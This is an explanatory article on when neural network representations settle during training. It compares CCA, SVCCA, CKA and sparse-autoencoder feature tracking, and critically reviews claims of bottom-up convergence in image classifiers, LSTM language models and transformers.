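# Claims that neural representations converge early in training, and how they have held up

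## What it means for a representation to settle

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error slightly on a batch of examples. Researchers who study representational convergence try to determine when during training the network's internal activity takes its final form, and whether some parts of the network settle before others.

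Two groups of findings dominate the subject. In 2017 and 2018, studies of image classifiers and of recurrent language models (which take in text one word at a time) reported bottom-up convergence, meaning that layers near the input reached their final state before layers near the output. Since late 2024, studies of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have followed individual patterns of activity inside a layer rather than whole layers. These studies report that the inputs a pattern responds to can become fixed early while the pattern keeps changing its position within the layer's activity. The two groups used different measurements, so whether their results agree depends on what each measurement can detect.

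### Representations and checkpoints

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. A layer with 500 neurons therefore produces a list of 500 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as the table of these activations over a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Because the inputs stay the same, any difference between the tables from two moments in training comes from the weights.

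Such comparisons require checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular training steps. Most developers publish only the final weights, so much of the transformer work relies on Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per model. Researchers usually take a transformer's activations from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

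Activations move very little in any one training step. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound for an idealised case. Suppose the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in error, never exceeds length G, and a unit of change in the weights moves the activations by at most L. A step with learning rate η (the factor that scales each update) then moves the activations by at most ηLG. Stability from one step to the next is therefore no evidence that a layer has finished learning, especially when the learning rate is low.

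### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often lack a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, and the pattern is a feature. Bricken and colleagues write a layer's activation vector x as

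$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1), and f_i(x) is the strength with which that feature is active on the input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns this decomposition from examples. Its encoder computes the strengths and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

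ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and b_e are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity so that only a few features are active on any one input. λ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. A common variant drops the activity penalty and keeps only the few strongest features for each input. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues keep 32 features per input in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026).

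The equation splits a feature into two parts that can change separately, its firing pattern and its direction. The firing pattern is the list of strengths f_i(x) over many inputs, a measurable stand-in for the feature's meaning. The direction d_i is the vector the feature contributes when it fires. Stecher and colleagues compare firing patterns over 20,000 token positions (a token is a word or piece of a word) by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

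Before making either comparison, a researcher has to decide which features at different checkpoints count as the same feature. Stecher and colleagues train a fresh SAE at each checkpoint and pair features whose firing patterns correlate at 0.5 or more. Xu and colleagues start each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE and follow each feature by its index. Crosscoders, a later design, learn one shared set of features for many checkpoints. The choice affects the result, because pairing by firing pattern excludes any feature whose pattern changed a lot between two checkpoints, so the remaining features will look stable in that respect.

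### A layer's information up to a linear map

The 2017 and 2018 studies worked with whole layers and used a looser idea of sameness. Suppose a layer's representation is the matrix X and the next layer multiplies it by weights W. If training changed X to XA, for some invertible matrix A, and W to A⁻¹W, the product would still be XW, so the network's output would not change. On this view, a layer has settled once its representation differs from the final one only by an invertible linear map. A linear readout can then extract everything from the layer that it could extract at the end of training.

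Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures similarity in this sense. Let R and R′ be a layer's representations at two checkpoints, with each column shifted to have mean zero. CCA finds one combination of neurons from each checkpoint, with coefficients w and w′, so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,w'} \frac{\langle Rw,\; R'w' \rangle}{\lVert Rw \rVert\, \lVert R'w' \rVert}$$

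CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has D correlations for a layer of D neurons. The usual score is their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_D)/D. In practice, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compute all the correlations at once as the singular values of the covariance matrix between the two representations, after rescaling each to unit covariance. Two common variants are SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions before the calculation, and projection-weighted CCA, which uses a weighted mean.

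Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object to the looser idea of sameness itself. An invertible map can stretch a faint direction until it dominates the layer. The next layer could compensate for that, but gradient descent would proceed differently from then on, since it learns fastest along directions of high variance. Two representations that CCA treats as identical can therefore have different futures in training. Kornblith and colleagues prefer centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pairs of inputs at one checkpoint with the same similarities at the other. For centred representations its linear form is

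$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top} R \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top} R \rVert_F\; \lVert R'^{\top} R' \rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others generally does not.

Once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps provably gives the same score to every full-rank representation, related or not. Chance also inflates canonical correlation analysis (CCA) scores when there are considerably fewer neurons than inputs. For two unrelated random representations with 500 neurons each, measured on 1,000 inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation is about 0.5.

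Averaging over a layer also hides detail. If one direction out of 512 changed completely and the rest stayed the same, the mean would fall only from 1 to 0.998, so a high CCA score is compatible with large changes in a few features. A low average can likewise hide features that are stable. Morcos and colleagues compared layers with their own final state and found that many of the individual correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off, while the combinations that stabilised early stayed stable. They inferred that the combinations still changing were noise the task does not need, because performance had already converged.

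### A two-dimensional example

A layer with two neurons and two features is enough to show that the measures can disagree. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that four inputs activate the two features with strengths (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The activation vectors are then the same four pairs.

By a later checkpoint, both directions have turned by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the strengths have not changed. The activation vectors are now (0, 2), (−1, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 0). The first neuron, which used to carry the first feature, now carries the second with its sign reversed. The late representation is still the early one multiplied by an invertible matrix, so every canonical correlation is 1. The first feature's firing pattern is 2, 0, 0, 0 at both checkpoints and the second's is 0, 1, 3, 0, so the correlation between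 each feature's early and late patterns is also 1. The cosine similarity between each feature's early and late directions is 0.

CCA and CKA respond differently to a smaller change. If the first direction stays at (1, 0) and only the second tilts, from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), again with the same strengths, the angle between the two features shrinks from 90 degrees to about 53.

| Measure | Both directions turn 90° | Only the second tilts |
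|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of firing patterns | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine, first feature's direction | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine, second feature's direction | 0 | 0.8 |

Cosine similarity alone cannot distinguish a rotation of the whole space from a rearrangement of the features within it. To tell them apart, one can fit the rotation that best aligns the two checkpoints (the orthogonal Procrustes problem) and then measure the remaining movement.

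Large turns of this kind occur between separately trained networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random starts and summarizes the result as "same function, mutually unintelligible interior coordinates". A fitted rotation relates one model's activations to another's. Within a single training run, a direction can turn without harm as long as the later layers that read it adjust their weights to match.

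But the choice of axes is not completely free. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should not be special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from evidence that in practice they are, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update for each coordinate separately. Training may therefore reach some orientations more easily than others.

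### Two yardsticks, and what random movement looks like

Whatever the measure, a study also needs something to compare each checkpoint with. Morcos and colleagues use the final checkpoint for whole layers, Xu and colleagues use it for feature directions, and Stecher and colleagues use it for both directions and firing patterns. Other studies use the neighbouring checkpoint, which gives a rate of change. Some compare every pair of checkpoints, as *Deep Ensembles* (2019) does within single training runs, using the cosine similarity of the weights and the share of predictions on which two checkpoints disagree.

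Similarity to the final checkpoint has to reach 1 at the end, because the last comparison is of the final checkpoint with itself. It also rises steadily on the way there, even for a process that never settles. Consider a random walk that starts at the origin of a space with very many dimensions and takes independent steps of equal typical size. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, use the fact that such steps are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the origin after t steps is then proportional to t. The position at the last step T equals the position at step t plus later steps that are nearly perpendicular to it, so the inner product of the two positions is also proportional to t. This gives

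$$\cos(x_t, x_T) \approx \frac{t}{\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{T}}$$

The cosine is 0.5 after 25% of the walk and 0.9 after 81%, although the walk moves as fast at the end as at the beginning.

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, which shrinks the late steps and steepens this curve. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the general case, in which the cosine tends to √(H_t/H_T), where H_t is the sum of the squared learning rates up to step t. The table applies this formula to three learning-rate schedules. The last has the shape the paper used for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights.

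| Share of training completed | Constant rate | Cosine-shaped decay to zero | Tenfold cuts at one third and two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 81% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the third schedule, a walk with no goal at all would appear to have converged by the halfway point.

Real training differs from a pure random walk. Singh and colleagues found that the weights of ResNet-50 moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk does, and that checkpoints became more alike after each cut in the learning rate. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's experiments, the spread of variance along real training paths resembled that of a random walk with drift, meaning a steady push in one direction. If anything, drift makes similarity to the final checkpoint a more misleading measure. A path that runs straight out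 from the origin has cosine 1 with its endpoint from the first step, when most of the distance is still left to cover.

Random movement can also look like late settling. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse a random walk with a pull towards a minimum, where each step first shrinks the position by a fraction α and then adds noise. After an initial climb, the walk wanders indefinitely at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum. Measured from the minimum, the cosine between the position at step t and the position at the last step, T, is then about (1 − α) raised to the power T − t. With α = 0.001, the cosine is 0.01 at 5,000 steps from the end, 0.37 at 1,000 steps and 0.90 at 100. A plot would show a long flat stretch and then rapid convergence just before the end of the run, whenever the experimenter stopped it. This case is relevant to feature directions because SAE training usually holds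 them at length 1, so they cannot keep growing outward as a random walk without the pull does.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints avoids the guaranteed final value of 1, but the results depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. Stecher and colleagues use checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. For the simple random walk at a constant learning rate, the cosines between neighbours from step 1,000 onward would be 0.32, 0.50, 0.71, 0.82 and 0.92. They rise because each gap is smaller relative to the number of steps already taken. A falling learning rate would push the later values higher.

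Comparisons within one run are safer. All the layers normally share a learning-rate schedule, so the schedule alone cannot make the lower layers settle first, although a given update may still move some layers further than others. Comparing a feature's firing pattern with its direction is harder. The first is measured by a correlation over thousands of mostly zero activations and the second by a cosine in hundreds of dimensions, and the two need not rise at the same pace under random movement. To know how much of the gap comes from learning, researchers would have to simulate both curves using their study's own checkpoints and learning rates.

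## Image classifiers in 2017: lower layers settle first

The claim of bottom-up convergence dates from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method of the same name for comparing layers. The researchers used it to follow two image classifiers through training and concluded that networks "broadly converge bottom up". They then used this order to design a training procedure that needs less computation.

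### How SVCCA compares two layers

SVCCA treats each neuron as a vector of its activations on m images. It treats a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. Two layers can span the same subspace even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

The first step applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer. An SVD finds perpendicular directions in order of how strongly the layer's activity varies along them, and gives each direction a singular value λ_i that measures this strength. Raghu and colleagues keep the strong directions and discard the weak ones, which they consider to be mostly noise. They describe the cut-off as 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up the singular values themselves, keeping the smallest number of directions m′ for which

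$$\sum_{i=1}^{m'} |\lambda_i| \;\ge\; 0.99 \sum_{i} |\lambda_i|$$

Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so this rule keeps more directions than the description implies. For a layer with singular values 100, 10 and 1, the rule keeps two directions, although the first alone accounts for 99% of the variance.

The second step runs CCA on the two reduced layers. The SVCCA similarity is the sum of the resulting correlations divided by the size of the smaller layer.

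An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows why the SVD comes first. Suppose a layer has 200 directions, of which 50 carry a signal that is identical at two checkpoints and 150 carry faint noise that differs between them. Ignoring chance correlations, the mean correlation under plain CCA is about 0.25, because CCA weights all 200 directions equally. If the SVD first removes the noise, the mean is 1. If the 150 directions were strong and useful but had changed between checkpoints, SVCCA would keep them and the score would correctly stay near 0.25.

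Raghu and colleagues also tested how many directions a layer needs. They trained two convolutional networks from different random starts, found the directions on which the two agreed most, and restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the top 25 of those directions. The network classified images almost as accurately as before, without retraining. This is good evidence that a layer uses far fewer dimensions than it has neurons, although the test chose directions by agreement between networks, whereas the SVD cut-off chooses them by variance.

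Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activity. At a fixed checkpoint this is an invertible linear operation, so plain CCA would give the layers before and after it a similarity of 1. Under SVCCA the similarity is slightly below 1, because the rescaling changes which directions the 99% cut-off keeps.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. To compare a layer with itself at another checkpoint, one can treat every grid position in every image as a separate input, so that each channel counts as one neuron. Positions in two different layers do not correspond, so comparing different layers requires treating each position in each channel as its own neuron, which makes the matrices very large. Raghu and colleagues made this comparison practical by first applying a Fourier transform to each channel.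 They proved that, for a set of images that includes every shifted copy of each image, the covariance matrix then splits into small blocks that a computer can process one at a time.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Both networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with random shifts applied to the images during training. The first was a plain convolutional network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer. The second was a residual network with three groups of ten convolutional blocks. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

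Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at several points during training with every layer of the finished network, and plotted the similarity scores as a grid. The diagonal of the grid shows how closely each layer resembles its own final state. In both networks, the diagonal scores approached 1 in the lower layers before the upper ones, and separate curves for each layer showed the same order. An appendix figure shows the same pattern in a recurrent language model.

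According to the caption, learning "broadly" happens bottom up and the lower layers "seem to solidify" first, but the layers at the very top do not follow the pattern. The abstract omits these qualifications, and the paper does not explain the exception. One plausible reason is that training pushes the output layer directly towards the correct labels, so its ten class scores can come close to their final values while the layers beneath are still changing.

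The evidence is a set of plots for two networks on one dataset, with no numerical estimate of when each layer settled or how far apart the layers were. The order in which layers settled is fairly robust to the problems with measuring similarity to the final checkpoint, because it comes from comparing layers within one run. Chance correlation is also unlikely to explain the order if the per-layer curves treated each spatial position as a separate input, because a low convolutional layer then has few neurons and a great many inputs.

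However, one property of the measure favours the lowest layer. If a first layer's filters cover 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image, each filter takes 27 numbers as input and, before the nonlinearity, outputs a weighted sum of them. With 27 or more randomly weighted filters, the outputs almost certainly span every weighted sum of those numbers. Any two layers that do this span the same subspace, so CCA gives them a similarity of 1 even if one is fully trained and the other is untrained. The nonlinearity and the SVD cut-off weaken this effect but may not remove it. A first layer can therefore look settled because its subspace hardly had to change, so a high score partway through training is hard to interpret without the score at step zero.

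### Freeze Training

If lower layers finish early, updating them for the rest of the run wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues proposed Freeze Training, which fixes the weights of layers in order from the bottom up. In the convolutional network, layer k of L stops training after a fraction k/L of the run. In the residual network, the layers in each block stop together, on the same kind of linear schedule.

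Freezing layers from the bottom up saves the most computation. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so the gradient for any layer has to pass through all the layers above it. Once every layer below some point is frozen, the backward calculation can stop there. Freezing an upper layer while lower layers are still training saves only the upper layer's own update, because gradients still have to pass through it.

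The paper reports that both networks took less computation to train and were more accurate on new images, in curves averaged over ten runs, but it gives no percentages in the text. The saving can be roughly estimated by assuming, as *FreezeOut* (Brock, Lim and colleagues, 2017) does, that the forward and backward passes through a layer take equal computation. If all L layers also take equal computation, the linear schedule saves (L − 1)/(4L) of the total, or about 21% for seven layers and close to 25% for a very deep network.

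The success of this procedure is weaker evidence for bottom-up convergence than it may seem, because a layer that would still be changing in an ordinary training run can sometimes be frozen without loss of accuracy. Once it is frozen, the layers above adapt to its output, and the final network only has to be as accurate as the original. Raghu and colleagues set the freezing schedule by layer number, without checking whether each layer had stopped changing, and they did not compare it with other freezing orders. They liken the gain in accuracy to that from early stopping, which ends training before a network overfits its examples. On that reading, the frozen layers would otherwise have kept changing and made the network slightly less accurate.

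A layer can even be dispensable without having learned anything. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset the weights of chosen layers in trained networks to their random initial values. Resetting some layers did no harm, and many of these layers had barely changed during training. Resetting other layers, which they call critical, damaged performance. Freezing one of the layers that could be reset safely at its initial weights throughout training would probably have hurt performance little, but it would be odd to say that such a layer had converged early.

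It is also possible to stop training a layer too soon, since a layer that looks nearly finished may still improve. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) develops a theory of deep learning in which training the higher layers helps correct errors in the lower layers' features. A lower layer that stops training too soon would miss those corrections.

Tests of freezing have had mixed results. FreezeOut lowers each layer's learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, starting with the first layer, and then drops the layer from the backward pass. Brock and colleagues tried it on three kinds of image network:

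| Network | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 76 layers | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Up to 20% less training time, with up to 3% more test errors in relative terms |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-100 | About 20% less training time with no loss of accuracy |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | No improvement |

On the Wide ResNet, FreezeOut did better than a control, an ordinary run with fewer passes through the data. The FreezeOut paper suggests that freezing may depend on skip connections, since VGG-16 has none. But the plain convolutional network in the SVCCA paper also had none, and Raghu and colleagues report a gain from freezing it.

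The timing also differs. Brock and colleagues' two recommended settings train the first layer for about half of the run, whereas the linear schedule of Freeze Training would stop training the first of seven layers after a seventh of the run. MosaicML's *Layer Freezing*, a documentation page for its training library, describes a method that follows both papers and tags it "Decreased Accuracy". One can often stop training the lower layers somewhat early with a small loss of accuracy, which is compatible with bottom-up convergence but could also happen without it.

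### How much of the order the architecture builds in

Some tendency towards a bottom-up order follows from the way a network computes. Layer ℓ takes the activations of the layer below, multiplies them by its weights and applies a nonlinearity φ, so that h_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}). For small changes,

$$\Delta h_\ell \approx D_\ell\,\big(\Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1}\big)$$

where D_ℓ contains the slopes of the nonlinearity. The first term is movement that comes from the layer's own weights. The second is movement that it inherits from below. The first layer inherits nothing because its input is the image, while the tenth layer inherits movement from nine others.

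Changes in a layer's weights also shift the activations of the layers above it, which is enough to make layers appear to converge from the bottom up even when all the weights settle at the same pace. Suppose that, at some point in training, the remaining changes to each layer's weights will shift that layer's activations by a squared distance of 0.02, relative to activation vectors of length 1. If these shifts are perpendicular to one another and pass upward at full strength, layer ℓ is a squared distance of 0.02ℓ from its final state, and its cosine similarity to that state is 1 − 0.01ℓ. The similarity is therefore 0.99 for the first layer and 0.90 for the tenth.

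The order is not inevitable, however. Movement below may fail to show up above for three reasons:

- The upper layer's weights may adjust to cancel it, as they can for any invertible linear change below.
- The upper layer may not respond to it, because the movement lies in directions that its weights ignore or reaches only neurons that the nonlinearity holds at zero.
- The measure may not register it, since CCA ignores invertible linear changes in the upper layer too.

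An upper layer can settle before a lower one if it doesn't use the neurons that are still changing. Suppose a lower layer has three equally active neurons, and the layer above takes input from only the first two. If those two have reached their final state while the third is still changing into something unrelated, the lower layer's mean canonical correlation with its final state is 2/3, while the upper layer's is 1. Morcos and colleagues found that many directions keep changing after performance levels off, which suggests that real networks also contain changes that later layers don't use. Because each layer depends on those below it, activations are still likely to settle from the bottom up, so finding that order doesn't show whether the lower layers' weights learn faster.

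### Evidence from weights and gradients

One way around the problem is to measure the weights, which do not inherit movement directly from the layers below. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, computed the relative change in each layer's weights from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next:

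$$\mathrm{RWC} = \frac{\lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{t-1} \rVert_1}$$

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. They trained three architectures on four datasets for 150 epochs at a constant learning rate, with five random starts for each combination. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

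| Network | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Change increases with depth | Increases, then levels off in the last block | Last block changes less than the third |
| VGG-19 | Early layers change least | Early layers change least, middle layers most | Last layers change least |
| AlexNet | Change increases with depth | Middle layers change most | Change increases with depth |

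The early layers usually changed less than the middle ones, so inheritance is probably not the full explanation. But the last layers of VGG-19 changed least of all on the two easier datasets. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a deep network does not need the full capacity of its last layers for an easy task. The much shallower AlexNet did not show this pattern on the same datasets, which fits their suggestion.

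They interpret a small weight change over a long period as a sign that a layer is nearing its optimum, but it could equally mean that the layer is learning slowly. The gradient for a low layer is a product of factors from all the layers above, so if ten layers each halve it, about a thousandth remains. *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2015), published two years before the SVCCA paper, treats slow learning in the initial layers as a known problem and gives each layer its own learning rate to correct it. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy with standard gradient descent from 68.8% to 70.1% after 5,000 updates, but the difference had vanished by 60,000. The method adjusts all the layers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adjusting the lowest ones.

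By contrast, Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) find in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* that shallower layers tend to converge faster than deeper ones. They call this pattern Layer Convergence Bias and attribute it to the error surface having flatter minima with respect to the weights of shallow layers, which makes the gradients there more stable and a better guide to the next weight update. They also report that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, which vary smoothly as the input changes, while deeper layers usually learn the high-frequency components. This fits an earlier finding that networks as a whole learn low frequencies first.

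Their explanation matters because it would give lower layers an advantage in learning, beyond the effect of higher layers inheriting movement from them. But flatness does not always speed up learning. For an error of ½kx², where k is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηk)x. At η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 leaves 90% of the distance to the minimum, while a curvature of 10 reaches the minimum in a single step. At a curvature of 19, the step overshoots and lands 90% of the original distance away on the other side, and above 20 each step moves x farther from the minimum. Flat minima therefore help a layer learn faster than the others only if the others' minima are steep enough to cause overshooting, or if gradient noise matters more than gradient size. The 2015 paper on layer-specific rates, by contrast, aims to speed up training where low curvature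 slows it down. Which effect dominates probably depends on the learning rate and the architecture, so the flatness argument alone is not enough to support a general rule that lower layers learn faster.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Related studies compare networks with each other, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about settling. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched neurons between networks of the same design that had started from different random weights. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare two finished networks in a similar way, and found that the first and last layers were alike while the middle layers differed more. *Convergence* in this sense means that networks arrive at similar representations, which does not show when either network stops changing.

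In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They compared corresponding layers before training and after each of the first ten epochs. For their main measure, they found the rotation or reflection that best maps one network's activations onto the other's (Procrustes alignment), then correlated the two. They used only the central position of each channel to keep the calculation manageable.

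Most of the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. Training raised average alignment over that of untrained networks by about 145% in the lower half of the networks and by 494% in the upper half. The lower layers still remained more closely aligned. Alignment also levelled off after the first epoch in vision transformers, which Kapoor and colleagues followed for 25 epochs, and in networks that learned without labels. They infer that shared input statistics and architecture drive most of the alignment, and that the final solution to the task matters less.

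We can't infer from any of this when a single network settles. If one network's representation at time t is X(t) and the other's is X(t)Q, for a fixed rotation Q, their alignment is perfect at every moment, however much X changes. Conversely, two networks could each settle early into representations that have little in common. The measurements are also too infrequent to test the order in which layers settle. With one measurement per epoch, any sequence within the first epoch would be missed, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine when in that epoch the alignment arose. They add that their measures may miss subtle changes later in training.

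Kapoor and colleagues also found that alignment in the earliest convolutional layers changed little with training and in some cases fell. They explain that these layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even before training, so two untrained networks already match well there. The same property could give the bottom layers in the 2017 SVCCA plots a head start that has little to do with learning.

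Even so, later writing often merges the two kinds of similarity. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, credits SVCCA with showing that networks trained from different initializations are strongly similar, with lower layers converging early into "compact shared subspaces". Raghu and colleagues found the early convergence by comparing each network with its own final state. They found the similarity between networks separately, by comparing them after training.

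## LSTM language models: three studies that disagree on layer order

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text one token at a time. It carries forward two lists of numbers, a hidden state and a memory cell, which learned gates partly erase and rewrite at each token. An LSTM language model uses the hidden state to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the word that comes next in the text.

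In a stacked LSTM, each layer passes its hidden state up to the next layer, and the top layer's hidden state produces the prediction.

Three studies from 2017 and 2018 compared each layer's hidden states during training with its states at the end of training, using a fixed text. Raghu and colleagues and Morcos and colleagues found that lower layers settled first, as in the image classifiers. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that the first layer of a two-layer model settled slightly after the second. The experiments differ in depth, data, training method and measure, so the cause of the disagreement is hard to isolate.

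| Study | LSTM layers | Training text | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 5 | Penn Treebank | SVCCA | Lower layers first |
| Morcos and colleagues | 3, and a deeper model | Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 | Projection-weighted CCA | Lower layers first |
| Saphra and Lopez | 2 | 227 million tokens of Wikipedia | SVCCA | Second layer slightly first |

### The evidence for a bottom-up order

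The 2017 evidence is a single figure in the appendix of the SVCCA paper. It shows a stacked LSTM learning from Penn Treebank, a small English corpus with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Raghu and colleagues write in the caption that lower layers converge faster than upper ones, but they add no analysis. Saphra (2021) remarked in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* that this study and the one by Morcos and colleagues investigated LSTMs "only tangentially".

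Morcos and colleagues ran a fuller test, using the code and settings from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017). The paper's standard model has three layers with 1,150 units, except that the last layer outputs only 400 numbers. Salesforce Research's published instructions for the code specify 500 epochs on Penn Treebank and 750 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice as large. On both texts, Morcos and colleagues found that lower layers approached their final state before upper ones.

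They repeated the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance, which, unlike CCA, do not ignore linear changes. The same order appeared, with considerably more noise. This agreement is useful evidence because an artefact of CCA would probably not show up under the other two measures.

Morcos and colleagues found a similar result for a deeper LSTM on WikiText-2 using projection-weighted CCA, but the result changed noticeably when they took the unweighted mean of the correlations. They concluded that the weighted mean reveals the bottom-up pattern more accurately. That argument would be circular if the only reason to prefer the weighted mean were that it gives the expected order. The distance controls reduce this worry, although they too compare each layer with its own final state.

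Layer size may explain part of the discrepancy. An unweighted mean counts every direction equally, so a wide lower layer can score below a narrow top layer if it has hundreds of directions that contribute little to the representation and have not yet converged. In the standard model, the lower layers have almost three times as many directions as the top one. If the deeper model had similar proportions, weighting would raise the lower layers' scores the most.

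The training method also makes the timing of convergence harder to interpret. Merity and colleagues keep the learning rate constant and, once performance on held-out text stops improving, start averaging the weights from successive steps. After k steps of averaging, the next step moves the average by only 1/(k + 1) of its distance from the new weights. If the checkpoints contained averaged weights, some of the late convergence came from the averaging. The averaging would affect every layer, so it could not easily create the bottom-up order.

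### How projection weighting works

Morcos and colleagues wanted the score to reflect how much of the layer's activity each canonical combination accounts for. Let h_i be the values of the i-th combination over all the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let z_j be the activations of neuron j on those inputs. The weight and the resulting similarity are

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde{\alpha}_i}{\sum_k \tilde{\alpha}_k}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i$$

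where ρ_i is the i-th canonical correlation. A combination receives a large weight if many neurons vary with it, or if a few neurons vary with it strongly. The neurons in the formula all come from one of the two representations, so exchanging the two can change the score.

The formula adds absolute values instead of squares, so the weight of a direction grows roughly with the standard deviation along it rather than the variance. The weight also depends on how the direction lies relative to the neurons. For the same variance, a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons gets ten times the weight of a direction confined to one neuron. Invertible linear maps leave the correlations ρ_i unchanged but can change the weights, so projection-weighted CCA loses some of the invariance that originally motivated CCA.

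Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Some directions carried a signal common to both representations, and the rest carried weak random noise that differed between them. As the share of noise directions rose, the unweighted mean fell sharply, SVCCA did somewhat better, and the projection-weighted score stayed nearly constant. The test shows that weighting recovers a strong common signal hidden among faint noise, but it cannot show that faint directions in a trained network are noise, because the researchers chose to make the noise faint.

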